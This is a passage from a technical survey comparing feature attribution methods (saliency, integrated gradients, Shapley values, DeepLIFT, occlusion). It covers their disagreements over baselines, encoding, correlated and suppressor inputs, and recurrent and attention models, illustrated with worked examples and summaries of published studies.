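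This works only if the baseline is a valid category or an average over valid ones. If every housing column in the baseline is 0, the owner's total is 1 in the first model and 0 in the second, even though the models make identical predictions. Dummy encoding avoids the problem by dropping one category's column, so a row of zeros stands for that category. With a zero baseline, anyone in the dropped category then gets no housing attribution.

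An embedding's coordinate system is arbitrary, but rotating it doesn't change a variable's total attribution under IG, because the sum over the variable's coordinates measures the effect of moving from one vector to another. Saliency sums absolute slopes, and this sum changes under rotation, so equivalent embeddings get different totals.

### Scaling and the meaning of zero

Analysts usually rescale numerical columns before training a network, which affects both the slopes and the meaning of a zero baseline. The lender's earlier linear score, f = 2a + 10b, shows both effects. Here a is the number of missed payments, b is the fraction of the limit in use, and the applicant has a = 3 and b = 0.1. The scaling constants come from the four past applicants in the earlier example, whose (a, b) values are (0, 0.2), (2, 0.4), (3, 0.6) and (3, 0.8).

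| Scaling | What zero represents | Saliency | Gradient × input |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | no missed payments, no credit in use | (2, 10) | (6, 1) |
| Divide by the largest absolute value | no missed payments, no credit in use | (6, 8) | (6, 1) |
| Stretch the observed range to 0–1 | the lowest observed values, (0, 0.2) | (6, 6) | (6, −1) |
| Standardize (subtract the mean, divide by the standard deviation) | the average applicant, (2, 0.5) | (2.4, 2.2) | (2, −4) |

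Standardizing multiplies each slope by its column's standard deviation, so saliency measures the response to a typical amount of variation instead of one unit. That makes columns easier to compare, but the result depends on which people are in the dataset. Credit use goes from five times as important as missed payments to slightly less important.

Gradient × input changes because its implicit baseline is all zeros, which represent the average applicant on the new scale. IG with a baseline of zeros changes in the same way. If the analyst converts the original baseline to the new scale instead of entering zeros again, both IG and baseline Shapley keep their original values.

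### Disagreement on two real tables

Krishna and colleagues' 2022 study made the disagreement between methods widely known. Its two tabular datasets were COMPAS, which describes 4,937 criminal defendants with seven features, and German Credit. The researchers trained a logistic regression, a neural network, a random forest and boosted trees on each dataset. They ran LIME and KernelSHAP on all four models, and four gradient methods on the logistic regression and the neural network. KernelSHAP used all 128 possible feature coalitions on COMPAS, and IG used 1,500 steps.

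For the COMPAS neural network, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for several defendants. Agreement was lower on German Credit, and the methods disagreed at least as much on the neural networks as on the logistic regressions. The researchers suggest that complex models may be harder to explain consistently, which is plausible but can't explain the disagreement on logistic regression, whose logit is linear. That disagreement must come from the difference between slopes and contributions, or from settings such as the baseline and the choice of output.

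In the study's interviews, 22 of the 25 data scientists said they almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 said they often saw disagreements. A separate online study gave 25 participants pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network. Those who had to choose between conflicting explanations chose KernelSHAP most often, 66.7 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent for gradient × input.

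Their reasons included a method's theory or publication date (33 percent), a match with their intuition (32 percent) and a belief that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data (23 percent). The last is a good reason when the model is a tree ensemble, but the model here was a neural network. The paper's most quoted result is that 86 percent relied on arbitrary heuristics or didn't know how to resolve disagreements. That figure represents only 12 of the 14 people who answered an open question.

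### Simulations of scaling, encoding and effect size

Koenen and Wright (2024) argue in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* that most of this disagreement comes from baselines. They repeated the COMPAS comparison with their own network and again found low agreement on rankings. But when they compared each feature's attributions across defendants, all the methods except plain gradients correlated highly.

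They then simulated data in which 12 independent features each add an effect to the outcome. For each feature, they correlated the true effects with the attributions over 1,000 test cases, and repeated each setting 200 times with newly trained networks. With standardized columns, most methods recovered the effects well and agreed with one another. Plain gradients failed, as they must for a linear effect, because the slope is the same for everyone and so can't reflect differences between people.

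Without centering, gradient × input became less accurate and less stable as the effects became more nonlinear. IG and DeepLIFT did too when the baseline was all zeros, but they recovered when it was the mean of each feature.

For categorical variables, the researchers compared integer codes, one-hot columns, dummy columns and binary codes, and summed the attributions for each variable. Integer codes also worked poorly with zero baselines. But the encoding changed the networks as well as the explanations. With 12 categories per variable, networks explained 48 percent of the variance with one-hot columns but only 37 percent with integer codes or dummy columns. The attribution methods alone therefore can't account for the differences between encodings.

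A second simulation gave features weak, medium or strong effects, with coefficients of 0.1, 0.4 and 1. Methods with an explicit baseline tracked strong effects closely, while the Shapley-based ones tended to do better on weak and medium effects. For yes-or-no features, plain gradients often had a strong negative correlation with the true effects. The gradient at 0 or 1 depends on the network's outputs near that value, and Koenen and Wright suspect that the networks behave oddly between and just beyond 0 and 1, where they have no training data.

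Gradients did much better in a third test, where the task was to identify the 10 of 20 features that the outcome depended on. For linear effects and for categories, ranking features by the size of their plain gradients (saliency) was almost perfectly accurate. IG and DeepLIFT with a single average baseline did noticeably worse. With that baseline, someone with an average income gets an income attribution near zero, however heavily the model relies on income. Saliency can therefore be the better choice for finding which columns a model uses, even though it can be a poor way to explain how much each contributed to a prediction.

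The study is good evidence that baselines cause much of the disagreement when features have separate effects, but it can't show how much comes from rules like the lender's two thresholds. Its simulated outcomes contain no interactions, so IG and Shapley values should agree for a network that learns them exactly, apart from any difference in baseline. In such an additive model, changing the baseline adds the same constant to all of a feature's attributions, which leaves their correlations unchanged.

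### Binning a column

Replacing exact ages with age bands turns a continuous column into a set of steps. Hwang and colleagues measured how this changes SHAP importance rankings for boosted trees that predict income from the census records of 46,144 people in Virginia. Age moved by as many as 20 places, and when it had been the most important feature, it often fell by three to five places. The table has only eight features, but the ranking counts each one-hot column separately, which makes a move of 20 places possible. Some of the movement also reflects differences between models, because they retrained the model for each set of bands.

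Patel removed the second complication by training one random forest on census data and leaving it unchanged. Patel replaced each age with the midpoint of its band before passing it to the forest, then explained the forest's predictions for the same 120 people under six banding schemes. The study also measured how much the explanations varied when only the random seed changed.

KernelSHAP's attribution for age changed by more than it varied between random seeds under all six schemes, with median ratios of change to variation from 2.4 to 59. LIME's attribution for age did so under only two schemes. But each before-and-after comparison used the same seed, so a change smaller than the variation between seeds could still be real. Depending on the scheme, 45 to 94 percent of people had a large change in their SHAP attribution for age without a change in predicted class.

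The rankings hardly changed. The median Spearman correlation was above 0.979, and the top three features typically stayed the same. This change is much smaller than the 20-place shift Hwang and colleagues found, probably because Patel kept the model fixed and ranked 12 whole variables.

Some of the change in SHAP is legitimate. Patel proves that for KernelSHAP, banding the ages inside the model is equivalent to explaining the original model for a person of the banded age against a background of banded ages. With three bands of equal width, the forest scores everyone under about 41 as if they were 29.2 years old, so the explanation for a 40-year-old should change.

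LIME has no such equivalence, because it fits its line to the original ages. By default, LIME's own software sorts each numerical column into quartiles and reports the effect of a value being in a given quartile. Patel had to turn this off to avoid comparing one kind of banding with another. With the default setting, a comparison of LIME and IG on a table sets the effect of being in a quartile against the effect of a change from a baseline.

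### Tabular foundation models

Newer models for tables reduce the computation needed for Shapley values. TabPFN is a neural network trained in advance to make predictions from tables, so it can handle a new table of moderate size without the usual training. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses it to estimate the conditional value function. TabPFN outperformed the best existing estimators in many cases, particularly when the explained model was smooth, so thresholds still seem to cause difficulty.

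*Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) introduces ShapPFN, a model that outputs Shapley values along with each prediction. These values matched KernelSHAP's with an R² of 0.963 and took 0.06 seconds to produce, compared with 610 seconds for KernelSHAP. Predictive performance was about the same as the baseline model's. This speed removes one of the main practical arguments for gradient methods on tables, but only for people willing to use ShapPFN as their predictor.

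*ExplainerPFN* (2026) estimates Shapley values without access to the explained model, using patterns learned from synthetic tables. Its raw outputs need not add up to the total that Shapley values require. It also can't distinguish two models that give the same predictions on the available rows but different ones on the mixed rows that baseline and marginal Shapley values depend on.

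## Correlated inputs and unrealistic combinations of values

Training data constrain a model only on the combinations of values they contain. When columns are correlated, many combinations never occur, yet both families of methods depend on how the model behaves on such combinations. Suppose an applicant is 55 and has worked for 30 years, and the baseline is a 20-year-old who has never worked. Baseline Shapley uses the model's score for a 20-year-old with 30 years of work. IG's straight line passes through more plausible combinations, such as a 37-year-old with about 15 years of work. But IG multiplies the change in age by the slope in age alone, which measures how the score changes as someone gets older without working any longer. Saliency uses the same kind of slope at the applicant's own values.

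For images, too, the inputs that baseline Shapley evaluates tend to be less realistic than those on IG's straight path. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that with a black baseline, IG runs the model on dimmer copies of a photograph, while baseline Shapley runs it on copies with some pixels replaced by black. But *Manifold Integrated Gradients* (2024) shows that the straight path also leaves the set of realistic images, and replaces it with a curved path that a generative model keeps inside that set.

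### A copied column

The earlier example of two identical columns, from Janzing and colleagues, shows how much freedom this leaves. Columns a and b always share the same value, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The model is f = a, and the input being explained is (1, 1).

The average output is ½, which leaves a gap of ½ to explain. Marginal Shapley attributes all of it to a, while conditional Shapley splits it equally between the two columns because the value of either one determines the other.

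The versions of the model in the table differ only where there are no data. They all output 0 at (0, 0) and 1 at (1, 1), so no test on real rows could distinguish them. IG and baseline Shapley use a baseline of zeros.

| Model | Saliency | IG | Baseline Shapley | Marginal Shapley | Conditional Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (½, 0) | (¼, ¼) |
| b | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, ½) | (¼, ¼) |
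| a, raised by 2 around the corner (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (2, −1) | (1, −½) | (¼, ¼) |
| a, plus 2(a − b) in a narrow band around the diagonal | (3, −2) | (3, −2) | (1, 0) | (½, 0) | (¼, ¼) |
| a, plus 2(a − b) only very close to (1, 1) | (3, −2) | about (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (½, 0) | (¼, ¼) |

In the last three rows, the methods disagree because they evaluate the model at different points. This is consistent with the theorem on when IG and baseline Shapley agree, since each change adds an interaction whose strength varies across the square. But these interactions don't affect predictions on real data.

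Real networks have gradients that point away from the data. Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, generated handwritten digits from ten underlying factors, so they knew which small changes would keep a digit realistic. They projected each attribution onto the directions of those changes and measured what fraction of its length remained. The fraction averaged 0.31 for plain gradients and 0.40 for gradient × input, compared with about 0.1 for a random vector. Training the network to resist adversarial changes raised the fraction for plain gradients to 0.68. They also prove that even a classifier with no test errors can have gradients at right angles to the realistic directions for more than 49 percent of inputs.

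Projection also gives gradient methods a counterpart to conditional Shapley values. If the shared value of a and b could be any number, the only realistic direction would be the diagonal, and projecting saliency onto it would give (½, ½) for all five models. So a method from either family can ignore the model's behavior off the data. But lying along realistic directions isn't enough to make an attribution valid, because, as Bordt and colleagues note, a random vector could do so without having anything to do with the model.

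### True to the model or true to the data

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) named the two sides of a long dispute in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* An attribution that is true to the model gives no credit to a column the model never uses. One that is true to the data depends only on the model's behavior on realistic inputs, and shares credit among columns that carry the same information.

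The best argument for the model side is the causal one from Janzing and colleagues, which holds even when the real characteristics influence each other. Age and years of work may be linked in the world, but changing the age entered into the model doesn't change the entry for years of work. The analyst therefore doesn't need to know how the real characteristics cause one another. An auditor who relied on conditional values might wrongly conclude that the model uses a column it never reads.

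Chen, Janizek and colleagues support this with a logistic regression trained on peer-to-peer loans. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and set them to their averages one at a time, up to ten features. Following the marginal ranking lowered the predicted log odds of default far more than following the conditional one. In a linear model, the marginal Shapley value of feature i is βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), where βᵢ is its weight and μᵢ its average, which is exactly how much the score falls when the feature is set to its average. The experiment therefore had to favor the marginal ranking, so it illustrates the marginal definition but isn't independent evidence for it.

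On the other side, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) argue in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* that a model's behavior on unrealistic inputs is easy to manipulate. If the other columns determine a person's sex, a developer can replace the sex column with a formula based on them. The model's decisions stay the same, but the marginal attribution to sex falls to zero. They tested an approximate version on census data by fine-tuning an income classifier with a penalty for depending on sex. The new network made the same prediction as the original for 98.5 percent of people. Averaged over the dataset, its marginal attribution to sex was zero, while the conditional attributions for the two networks were similar.

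The other main experiment concerns outliers. In most rows of a synthetic dataset, all 20 features were noisy readings of the same hidden 0 or 1. In 1 percent of rows, the first five features were readings of the opposite value. An isolation forest, a tree-based outlier detector, found these rows with perfect accuracy. An explanation counted as wrong if those five features didn't receive the five largest attributions. Marginal Shapley values were wrong for a quarter of outliers with very little noise and for two-thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional values were wrong far less often. The marginal method combines values from different rows, and mixing readings of 0 with readings of 1 creates another outlier, so the forest flags the combined row whether or not it includes the five odd values.

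Marginal values correctly describe how the forest responds to spliced rows, but someone who asks why a transaction looks suspicious wants to know how it differs from real transactions. The census result is less clear-cut because the fine-tuned network may well have stopped using the sex column. An attribution of zero would then be correct about the network's computation, but it would not show that the decisions still track sex. An auditor can check for that by comparing decisions with sex, without any attribution method.

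Conditional values also have a drawback. As a model approaches the best possible predictor, they come to describe how informative each feature is about the outcome, so any two such models get the same explanation. Frye and colleagues saw this in a random forest that predicted LSD use from ten yes-or-no features. They trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of features and calculated the average gain in accuracy from adding each feature. The original forest's conditional values closely matched these gains. A scientist may want this information, but it is little help in debugging a particular forest.

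Whether marginal or conditional values are better depends on the question. Marginal values are better for a rejected applicant who wants to know what drove the score, provided the features can change separately. If they can't, the attribution describes an applicant who could not exist. Conditional values are better for finding the genes behind a drug response. Chen, Janizek and colleagues simulated a response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and fitted a lasso, which tends to pick one gene from each correlated group. Conditional values recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal values did. But marginal values did about as well when the researchers fitted an elastic net, which spreads weight across correlated genes. This approach took seconds, while estimating the conditional values took six hours.

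Users' preferences don't settle the matter either. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts rated one version of Shapley values the clearest, although it draws each absent feature independently and so produces even less realistic rows than the marginal version.

### Retraining and grouping

Lenders retrain their models regularly, and a new model may make nearly the same predictions while relying on different columns that carry the same information. *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations* (Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues, 2021) proves that, when features are dependent, a tiny change in a model's predictions on the data can produce an arbitrarily large change in its marginal attributions. Conditional attributions don't have this problem. But both kinds can divide credit among so many related columns that each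 one ranks below a less informative column that is unrelated to the others.

Their remedy is to treat related columns as one feature. If the groups are independent, the marginal and conditional values for whole groups are equal, because swapping in a whole group from another row no longer creates an unrealistic combination. In the copied-column table, the group's attribution is ½ under both value functions. Grouping also stabilizes saliency, IG and baseline Shapley, because their attributions to a and b sum to 1 in every row. It doesn't show which copy the program reads, but users often don't need that information.

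### Three linear forecasts

Neighboring readings in a time series are often close to being copies of each other. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026), a preprint from July, tests what attribution methods do with them. Its models forecast the next value from an earlier step x₁ and a later step x₂:

f₁ = βx₂

f₂ = βx₂ + γx₁

f₃ = βx₂ + γ(x₂ − δx₁)

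For f₁ and f₂, the later step is x₂ = δx₁ plus random noise. For f₃, x₂ equals δx₁ exactly, so on all real data the bracket is zero and f₃ makes the same forecasts as f₁.

The preprint requires that models that agree on the data get the same attributions, and that an input get zero if it is independent of the forecast once the other inputs are known. According to the preprint, x₁ should get zero under f₁ and f₃ and a nonzero value under f₂. The table gives the average size of each method's attribution to x₁.

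| Method | f₁ (should be 0) | f₂ (should not be 0) | f₃ (should be 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Saliency, SmoothGrad | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| TimeSHAP | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| TS-MULE | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| ShapTime | 1.27 | 1.60 | 1.80 |
| FIT, WinIT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Dynamask | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

KernelSHAP and IG belong to opposite families but make the same error on f₃. On a linear model, both multiply the weight of x₁ by its distance from the baseline, so evaluating a model outside the data distribution doesn't alone explain why the families disagree. The figures are consistent with γ = δ = 0.5, which gives x₁ a weight of 0.5 in f₂ and −0.25 in f₃. Saliency values are the absolute values of these weights. IG's values are about 0.8 times as large because a standard normal variable is on average about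 0.8 away from zero.

The last six methods in the table are perturbation methods adapted to time series, and they differ from one another more than KernelSHAP differs from IG. FIT and WinIT replace a removed reading with one that is likely under a learned model given the rest of the series, while Dynamask replaces it with a value from a smoothed version of the series. All three give x₁ zero under f₃, but FIT and WinIT also miss the real effect of x₁ in f₂. Any nonzero score counts as an attribution, so a score of 0.01 is a failure for TS-MULE and a success for Dynamask.

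The preprint also includes a theorem that both marginal and conditional SHAP give x₁ credit under f₁. The table contradicts this for marginal SHAP, since KernelSHAP gives x₁ zero, as a marginal method must for an input with no weight. The argument holds for conditional Shapley values. Knowing the earlier step helps to predict the later one, so x₁ gets half of βδx₁ when the average reading is zero.

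A more serious problem comes from the rule that an input should get zero if it is independent of the forecast given the other inputs. When x₂ = δx₁ exactly, each step determines the other, so the forecast is independent of either step once the other is known. The rule then gives zero to both steps, even though the forecast varies between series and depends only on them. In the copied-column example, it would give (0, 0) when the gap to explain is ½, so no method that satisfies completeness can follow the rule here. Occlusion failed in the same way for the applicant with both a default and a bankruptcy.

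The rule is also unstable, because any noise in x₂, however small, makes f₃ depend on x₁ given x₂ and so changes the required answer from zero to nonzero. The result for f₃ is therefore strong evidence that attributions can depend on off-data behavior, but weak evidence that zero is the correct value for the earlier step.

The rule that a feature scores zero if it adds nothing to the others makes more sense for deciding which columns to drop. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) defines a feature's conditional importance as the predictive performance it adds after all the others, whereas Shapley importance shares credit among redundant features. *MinShap* (2026) describes a chain in which each feature influences the next and only the last affects the outcome directly. The earlier features add nothing once the last is known, so an analyst can safely drop them,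 but they can still have positive Shapley values. If two columns are identical, an analyst can drop either one but not both, and a score of zero for each hides this.

### Inputs that only cancel noise

Some inputs carry no information about the outcome by themselves but still improve the prediction. Suppose one microphone records a signal z, which is 1 or −1, plus a hum, and a second records only the hum. The second recording contains no information about z, but subtracting it from the first leaves exactly z. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable.

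If the signal is 1 and the hum is 2, the microphones read 3 and 2, and the model x₁ − x₂ outputs 1. In the table, the baseline is all zeros for methods that need one, and the hum is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 4.

| Method | Signal and hum, x₁ | Hum only, x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 1 | −1 |
| Occlusion, IG, baseline and marginal Shapley | 3 | −2 |
| Conditional Shapley | 0.82 | 0.18 |
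| Covariance with the model's output | 1 | 0 |

The hum still gets credit under conditional values. Knowing the hum alone doesn't change the expected output, but once x₁ is known, adding the hum raises the expected output from 0.64 to 1, and the Shapley value counts half of that gain.

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derive formulas for a more general version, in which the noise in the two inputs has correlation c and standard deviations s₁ and s₂. The best linear classifier gives the suppressor −c·s₁/s₂ times the weight of the informative input, so the suppressor can have the larger weight. Saliency, LIME, IG, and marginal and conditional Shapley values all assign it importance whenever c is not zero. So does permutation importance, which shuffles a column and measures the loss of accuracy. The paper's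 formula for IG squares the feature values, which can't be right because IG for a linear model is the weight times the change from the baseline. IG still assigns the suppressor importance when c is not zero and the suppressor's value differs from the baseline.

The methods that give the suppressor zero all use statistics from the data. One is the covariance in the table's last row, known as the activation pattern. Another, FIRM, measures how much the model's average output varies with one feature when the others follow their natural correlations. Shapley values that divide up the model's R², the share of variance it explains, also give zero if the analyst uses one model trained on both inputs, but not if they train a new model for each subset of inputs.

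Whether crediting a suppressor is an error again depends on the question being asked. Wilming and colleagues call a feature important only if it is statistically associated with the outcome. By that standard the hum should get zero, but the model would perform much worse without it, and an attribution that is true to the model should show this. The standard also fails when features matter only in combination. If an outcome is 1 exactly when two independent fair coins differ, neither coin alone is associated with it, so both would count as unimportant even though together they determine it completely.

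Their standard is more useful when someone plans to act on the explanation. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) points out that changing a suppressor can change a model's output without affecting the real outcome. *Feature salience* (2026) gives the example of a watermark that gets a high attribution because the model uses it to cancel unwanted variation in an image. Someone who saw only the attributions could wrongly conclude that the model uses the watermark as a shortcut to the answer. *cc-Shapley* (2026) argues that telling such cases apart requires knowing how the features cause one another.

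It is unclear how often this matters in practice. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found the same failures in simulations, but says that the effect is hard to estimate and probably varies between fields. A partial remedy exists for nonlinear models. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) converts the local weights from LIME, KernelSHAP or a gradient method into something like the activation pattern. On a benchmark of synthetic tasks with known answers, this reduced the false credit and outperformed the other methods tested.

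## Memory, gates and attention in sequential models

A tabular model receives all the columns of a table at once, but a recurrent network reads a sequence one step at a time. At step t it combines the new input x(t) with a hidden state h(t−1), a vector of numbers that carries information from the earlier steps. The first input can therefore affect the final output only through the hidden states in between. A Transformer's attention layers connect each position directly to the others, so information doesn't have to pass through every intermediate step.

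### Forgetting and saturation

Suppose the score S depends on the last state, h(T). By the chain rule, its derivative with respect to an earlier input is

∂S/∂x(t) = ∂S/∂h(T) · [ ∂h(T)/∂h(T−1) · … · ∂h(t+1)/∂h(t) ] · ∂h(t)/∂x(t)

The bracket contains one factor for each step between t and T. In a network with many hidden units, each factor is a matrix. If the factors are smaller than 1, their product shrinks exponentially with distance, and saliency for early inputs approaches zero. A small product can have two different explanations, which two tiny recurrent models can distinguish.

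The first model is h(t) = 0.5h(t−1) + x(t). It starts from h(0) = 0 and reads a single event, x(1) = 1, followed by four zeros. The score is h(5). Each zero input halves the state, so the score is 0.5⁴ = 0.0625. The slope in x(1), the drop in score when the event is removed, and the IG attribution are also 0.0625. All three methods give the event little credit because little of its effect remains in the state by step 5.

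The second model is h(t) = tanh(3h(t−1) + 3x(t)), with the same event. The function tanh maps any number into the range from −1 to 1 and is almost flat near both ends. The event pushes the state up to 0.995, and the factor of 3 on the previous state keeps it there, so the score is also 0.995. But each step multiplies the gradient by 3(1 − h(t)²), which is about 0.03, so after five steps the gradient is about 0.00000003. Without the event, every state would be 0, so occlusion gives 0.995. IG also gives 0.995, because only one input differs from the baseline of zeros and completeness assigns it the whole difference in score.

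This model retains the event in memory almost perfectly. The event's saliency is close to zero because a slightly larger or smaller event would have left the same memory. This is the saturation problem from the section on gradients, repeated at every step.

A second event at step 3 makes the other methods disagree as well. The last column of the table gives attributions for steps 1 and 3.

| Method | Forgetting model, one event | Saturated model, one event | Saturated model, two events |
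|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.0625 | 0.00000003 | about (0, 0) |
| Occlusion | 0.0625 | 0.995 | about (0, 0) |
| Integrated gradients | 0.0625 | 0.995 | (0.895, 0.100) |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale) | 0.0625 | 0.995 | (0.496, 0.499) |
| Baseline Shapley | 0.0625 | 0.995 | (0.497, 0.497) |

Either event is enough to saturate the state, so occlusion assigns negligible importance to both. Baseline Shapley and DeepLIFT split the credit almost equally, while IG gives nine-tenths of it to the earlier event. Both events are very small at the start of IG's path, and the model triples a small state at every step, so an event at step 1 affects the score nine times as much as an equally small one at step 3. The same model can therefore have vanishing saliency for early inputs and an IG attribution that favors them.

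That rapid growth also makes the integral hard to approximate. With one event, the slope is 243 at the baseline and falls almost to zero within the first few percent of the path. The true value is 0.995, but the usual sum over evenly spaced points gives 0.0007 with 20 steps and 0.013 with 50. It needs about 2,500 steps to come within 5 percent. *A Systematic Benchmark of Explainable Methods for Temporal Attribution in Sequential Recommendation* (2026) runs IG with 20 steps. That may be enough for its models, but on a saturated recurrence like this one, using too few steps could lead a study to report that IG had missed the event. Comparing the total attribution with the gap in output between the input and the baseline would reveal the error.

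### Gates

Most recurrent networks in use have gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that multiply other signals. Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretation of Time-Series Deep Models*, set out the equations of the main designs. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) keeps a memory cell c(t) alongside its state:

c(t) = f(t) · c(t−1) + i(t) · c̃(t)

h(t) = o(t) · tanh(c(t))

The forget gate f sets how much of the old memory is kept, the input gate i sets how much of the new content c̃ is added, and the output gate o sets how much of the memory passes to the rest of the network. The network computes all three gates from the current input and the previous state. The gated recurrent unit (GRU) is simpler and uses one gate u to mix the new content h̃(t) with the previous state h(t−1): h(t) = u · h̃(t) + (1 − u) · h(t−1).

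Every gate multiplies one value by another, and there is no unique way to divide a product into contributions from its factors. Suppose input a controls a gate that opens sharply at 0.7, and input b supplies the content. The score is s(100(a − 0.7)) · b, where s is the sigmoid function. When both inputs go from 0 to 1, the score rises by 1, and this is the change to attribute.

| Method | Gate input a | Content b | Total |
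|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Occlusion | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Baseline Shapley | ½ | ½ | 1 |
| DeepLIFT, ordinary derivative for the product | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Deep SHAP | ½ | ½ | 1 |

Saliency assigns the gate zero because the gate is already fully open and a small change in a would not close it. Under IG, the gate's share equals the point at which it opens, so a gate that opened at 0.3 would get 0.3. IG and baseline Shapley disagree here because the sigmoid makes the strength of the interaction vary with a. They give the same answer for the plain product ab, so multiplication alone doesn't cause the disagreement.

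In an LSTM, the same input often feeds both the gate and the content. If a and b are the same feature, IG and baseline Shapley assign it the full change in output, which is 1. DeepLIFT with the ordinary derivative still assigns it 2, because it adds the contributions through the gate and the content.

Gates can also erase memory. Suppose an early event m writes to the memory and a later event r clears it, so the score is m(1 − r). The score is 0 when both events are present, the same as when neither is. Occlusion gives m an attribution of 0 because removing it changes nothing, and gives r −1 because removing it restores the memory. IG and baseline Shapley both give m ½ and r −½, crediting m with a contribution that r cancels. A doctor who wants to know which readings affect the current alarm may prefer occlusion, while someone tracing how the model handled the whole record may prefer IG or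 baseline Shapley.

### Vanishing saliency in trained networks

The forget gate largely determines how far back an LSTM's gradient reaches. Along the direct route through the memory cell, the derivative of the final state with respect to an earlier cell is

o(T) · (1 − tanh²(c(T))) · f(T) · f(T−1) · … · f(t+1)

The product of the forget gates over 50 steps is about 0.005 if every gate is at 0.9, and about 0.6 if every gate is at 0.99. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019), in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*, also identify the forget gate as the main control, but their formula repeats the first two factors at every step. Memory passes from cell to cell without going through the output gate, so these factors apply only once on that route, and the formula overstates how quickly the gradient fades.

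Their experiments used noise with 100 features and 100 time steps. They added 1 to a block of the values for one class and subtracted 1 for the other, and measured how well saliency overlapped with the block. Their remedy is input-cell attention. At each step, it gives the LSTM a weighted mixture of all the inputs read so far instead of only the current input. The last step then has a direct connection to the first input, so the gradient no longer has to travel through every state.

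| Steps containing the signal | Accuracy, plain LSTM | Overlap, plain LSTM | Overlap, input-cell attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 30 | 53.4% | 0.000 | 0.103 |
| 30 to 70 | 98.6% | 0.000 | 0.124 |
| 70 to 100 | 100% | 0.019 | 0.110 |

The first row is weak evidence against saliency. A network with 53.4 percent accuracy on two classes has barely learned to use the early signal, so an explanation that ignores it may be correct. The second row is much stronger evidence, because the network must be using the middle block to reach 98.6 percent accuracy, yet the overlap is still zero to three decimals. However, the overlap measure compares the sizes of the saliency values with the sizes of the inputs, so uniformly small saliency values would score near zero even if they ranked the right cells first.

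Ismail and colleagues also ran a test that doesn't depend on this measure, using networks trained to recognize from brain scans which task a person was performing. Removing the 10 percent of values that the plain LSTM's saliency ranked highest lowered its accuracy by 2 percent, while removing the values that the attention model's saliency ranked highest lowered the plain LSTM's accuracy by 6 percent. The plain LSTM was therefore relying on values that its own saliency had missed. Each scan ended with a rest period that contained no usable information about the task, and more than 70 percent of the plain LSTM's top-ranked values came from that period.

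In the reviews published by the machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2019), one reviewer made the strong objection that input-cell attention puts an attention mechanism in front of an ordinary LSTM, whose own gradients still vanish. The result is a different model with more readable gradients, so it can't explain an already trained LSTM. It can also be less accurate. When the position of the signal varied from example to example, it reached 77.6 percent accuracy, while an LSTM with attention over its hidden states reached 100 percent. If an existing network is saturated, switching from saliency to a method that compares the input with a baseline is the more direct remedy.

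### Attention and masking

An attention layer gives each position i a score aᵢ, converts the scores into weights and returns a weighted average of the positions' values uᵢ:

wᵢ = exp(aᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(aⱼ), output = Σᵢ wᵢuᵢ

Softmax converts the attention scores into weights that sum to 1. When one position loses weight, the others gain it, and the effect of a removal depends on exactly what the program removes. Suppose three positions have scores of 0.69, 0 and 0, which give weights of ½, ¼ and ¼. If their values are 4, 8 and 0, the output is 4.

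| Change to the first position | Weights | Output | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (½, ¼, ¼) | 4 | |
| Set its value to 0 and keep the weights | (½, ¼, ¼) | 2 | 2 |
| Set its whole input vector to 0 | (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) | 2.67 | 1.33 |
| Mask it | (0, ½, ½) | 4 | 0 |

The third row applies to a layer without constant terms, where a vector of zeros has a score of 0 and still gets a third of the attention. Masking instead sets the score to minus infinity, which makes the weight zero. The first position holds half the attention, but masking it doesn't change the output because the remaining positions still average 4. The gradient of the output with respect to that position's score, wᵢ(uᵢ − output), is also zero. An attention weight alone therefore can't show how much a position affects the output.

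Softmax also makes each position's attention weight a ratio that depends on the scores at all positions, so an attention layer does not have the form that would guarantee that IG and baseline Shapley agree.

Masking can remove an input from a Transformer without a replacement value. Hertel, Pütz and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers*, use it to compute Shapley values. Their model, SHAPformer, predicts a week of hourly electricity demand from the previous week and from calendar and weather data. An ordinary Transformer may behave arbitrarily when a position is masked, so they mask each group of inputs with 50 percent probability during training. The trained model can then forecast from any subset of the groups.

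SHAP's Permutation Explainer, the standard alternative in the SHAPformer study, replaces removed values with values from other dates, so it can produce impossible sequences in which Friday noon follows Monday midnight. It treats 2,184 hourly values as separate features and needs about 4.4 million model runs for one explanation with ten random orders. SHAPformer uses only 13 feature groups on the real data, seven of them for the past seven days of demand, and evaluates every subset of these groups.

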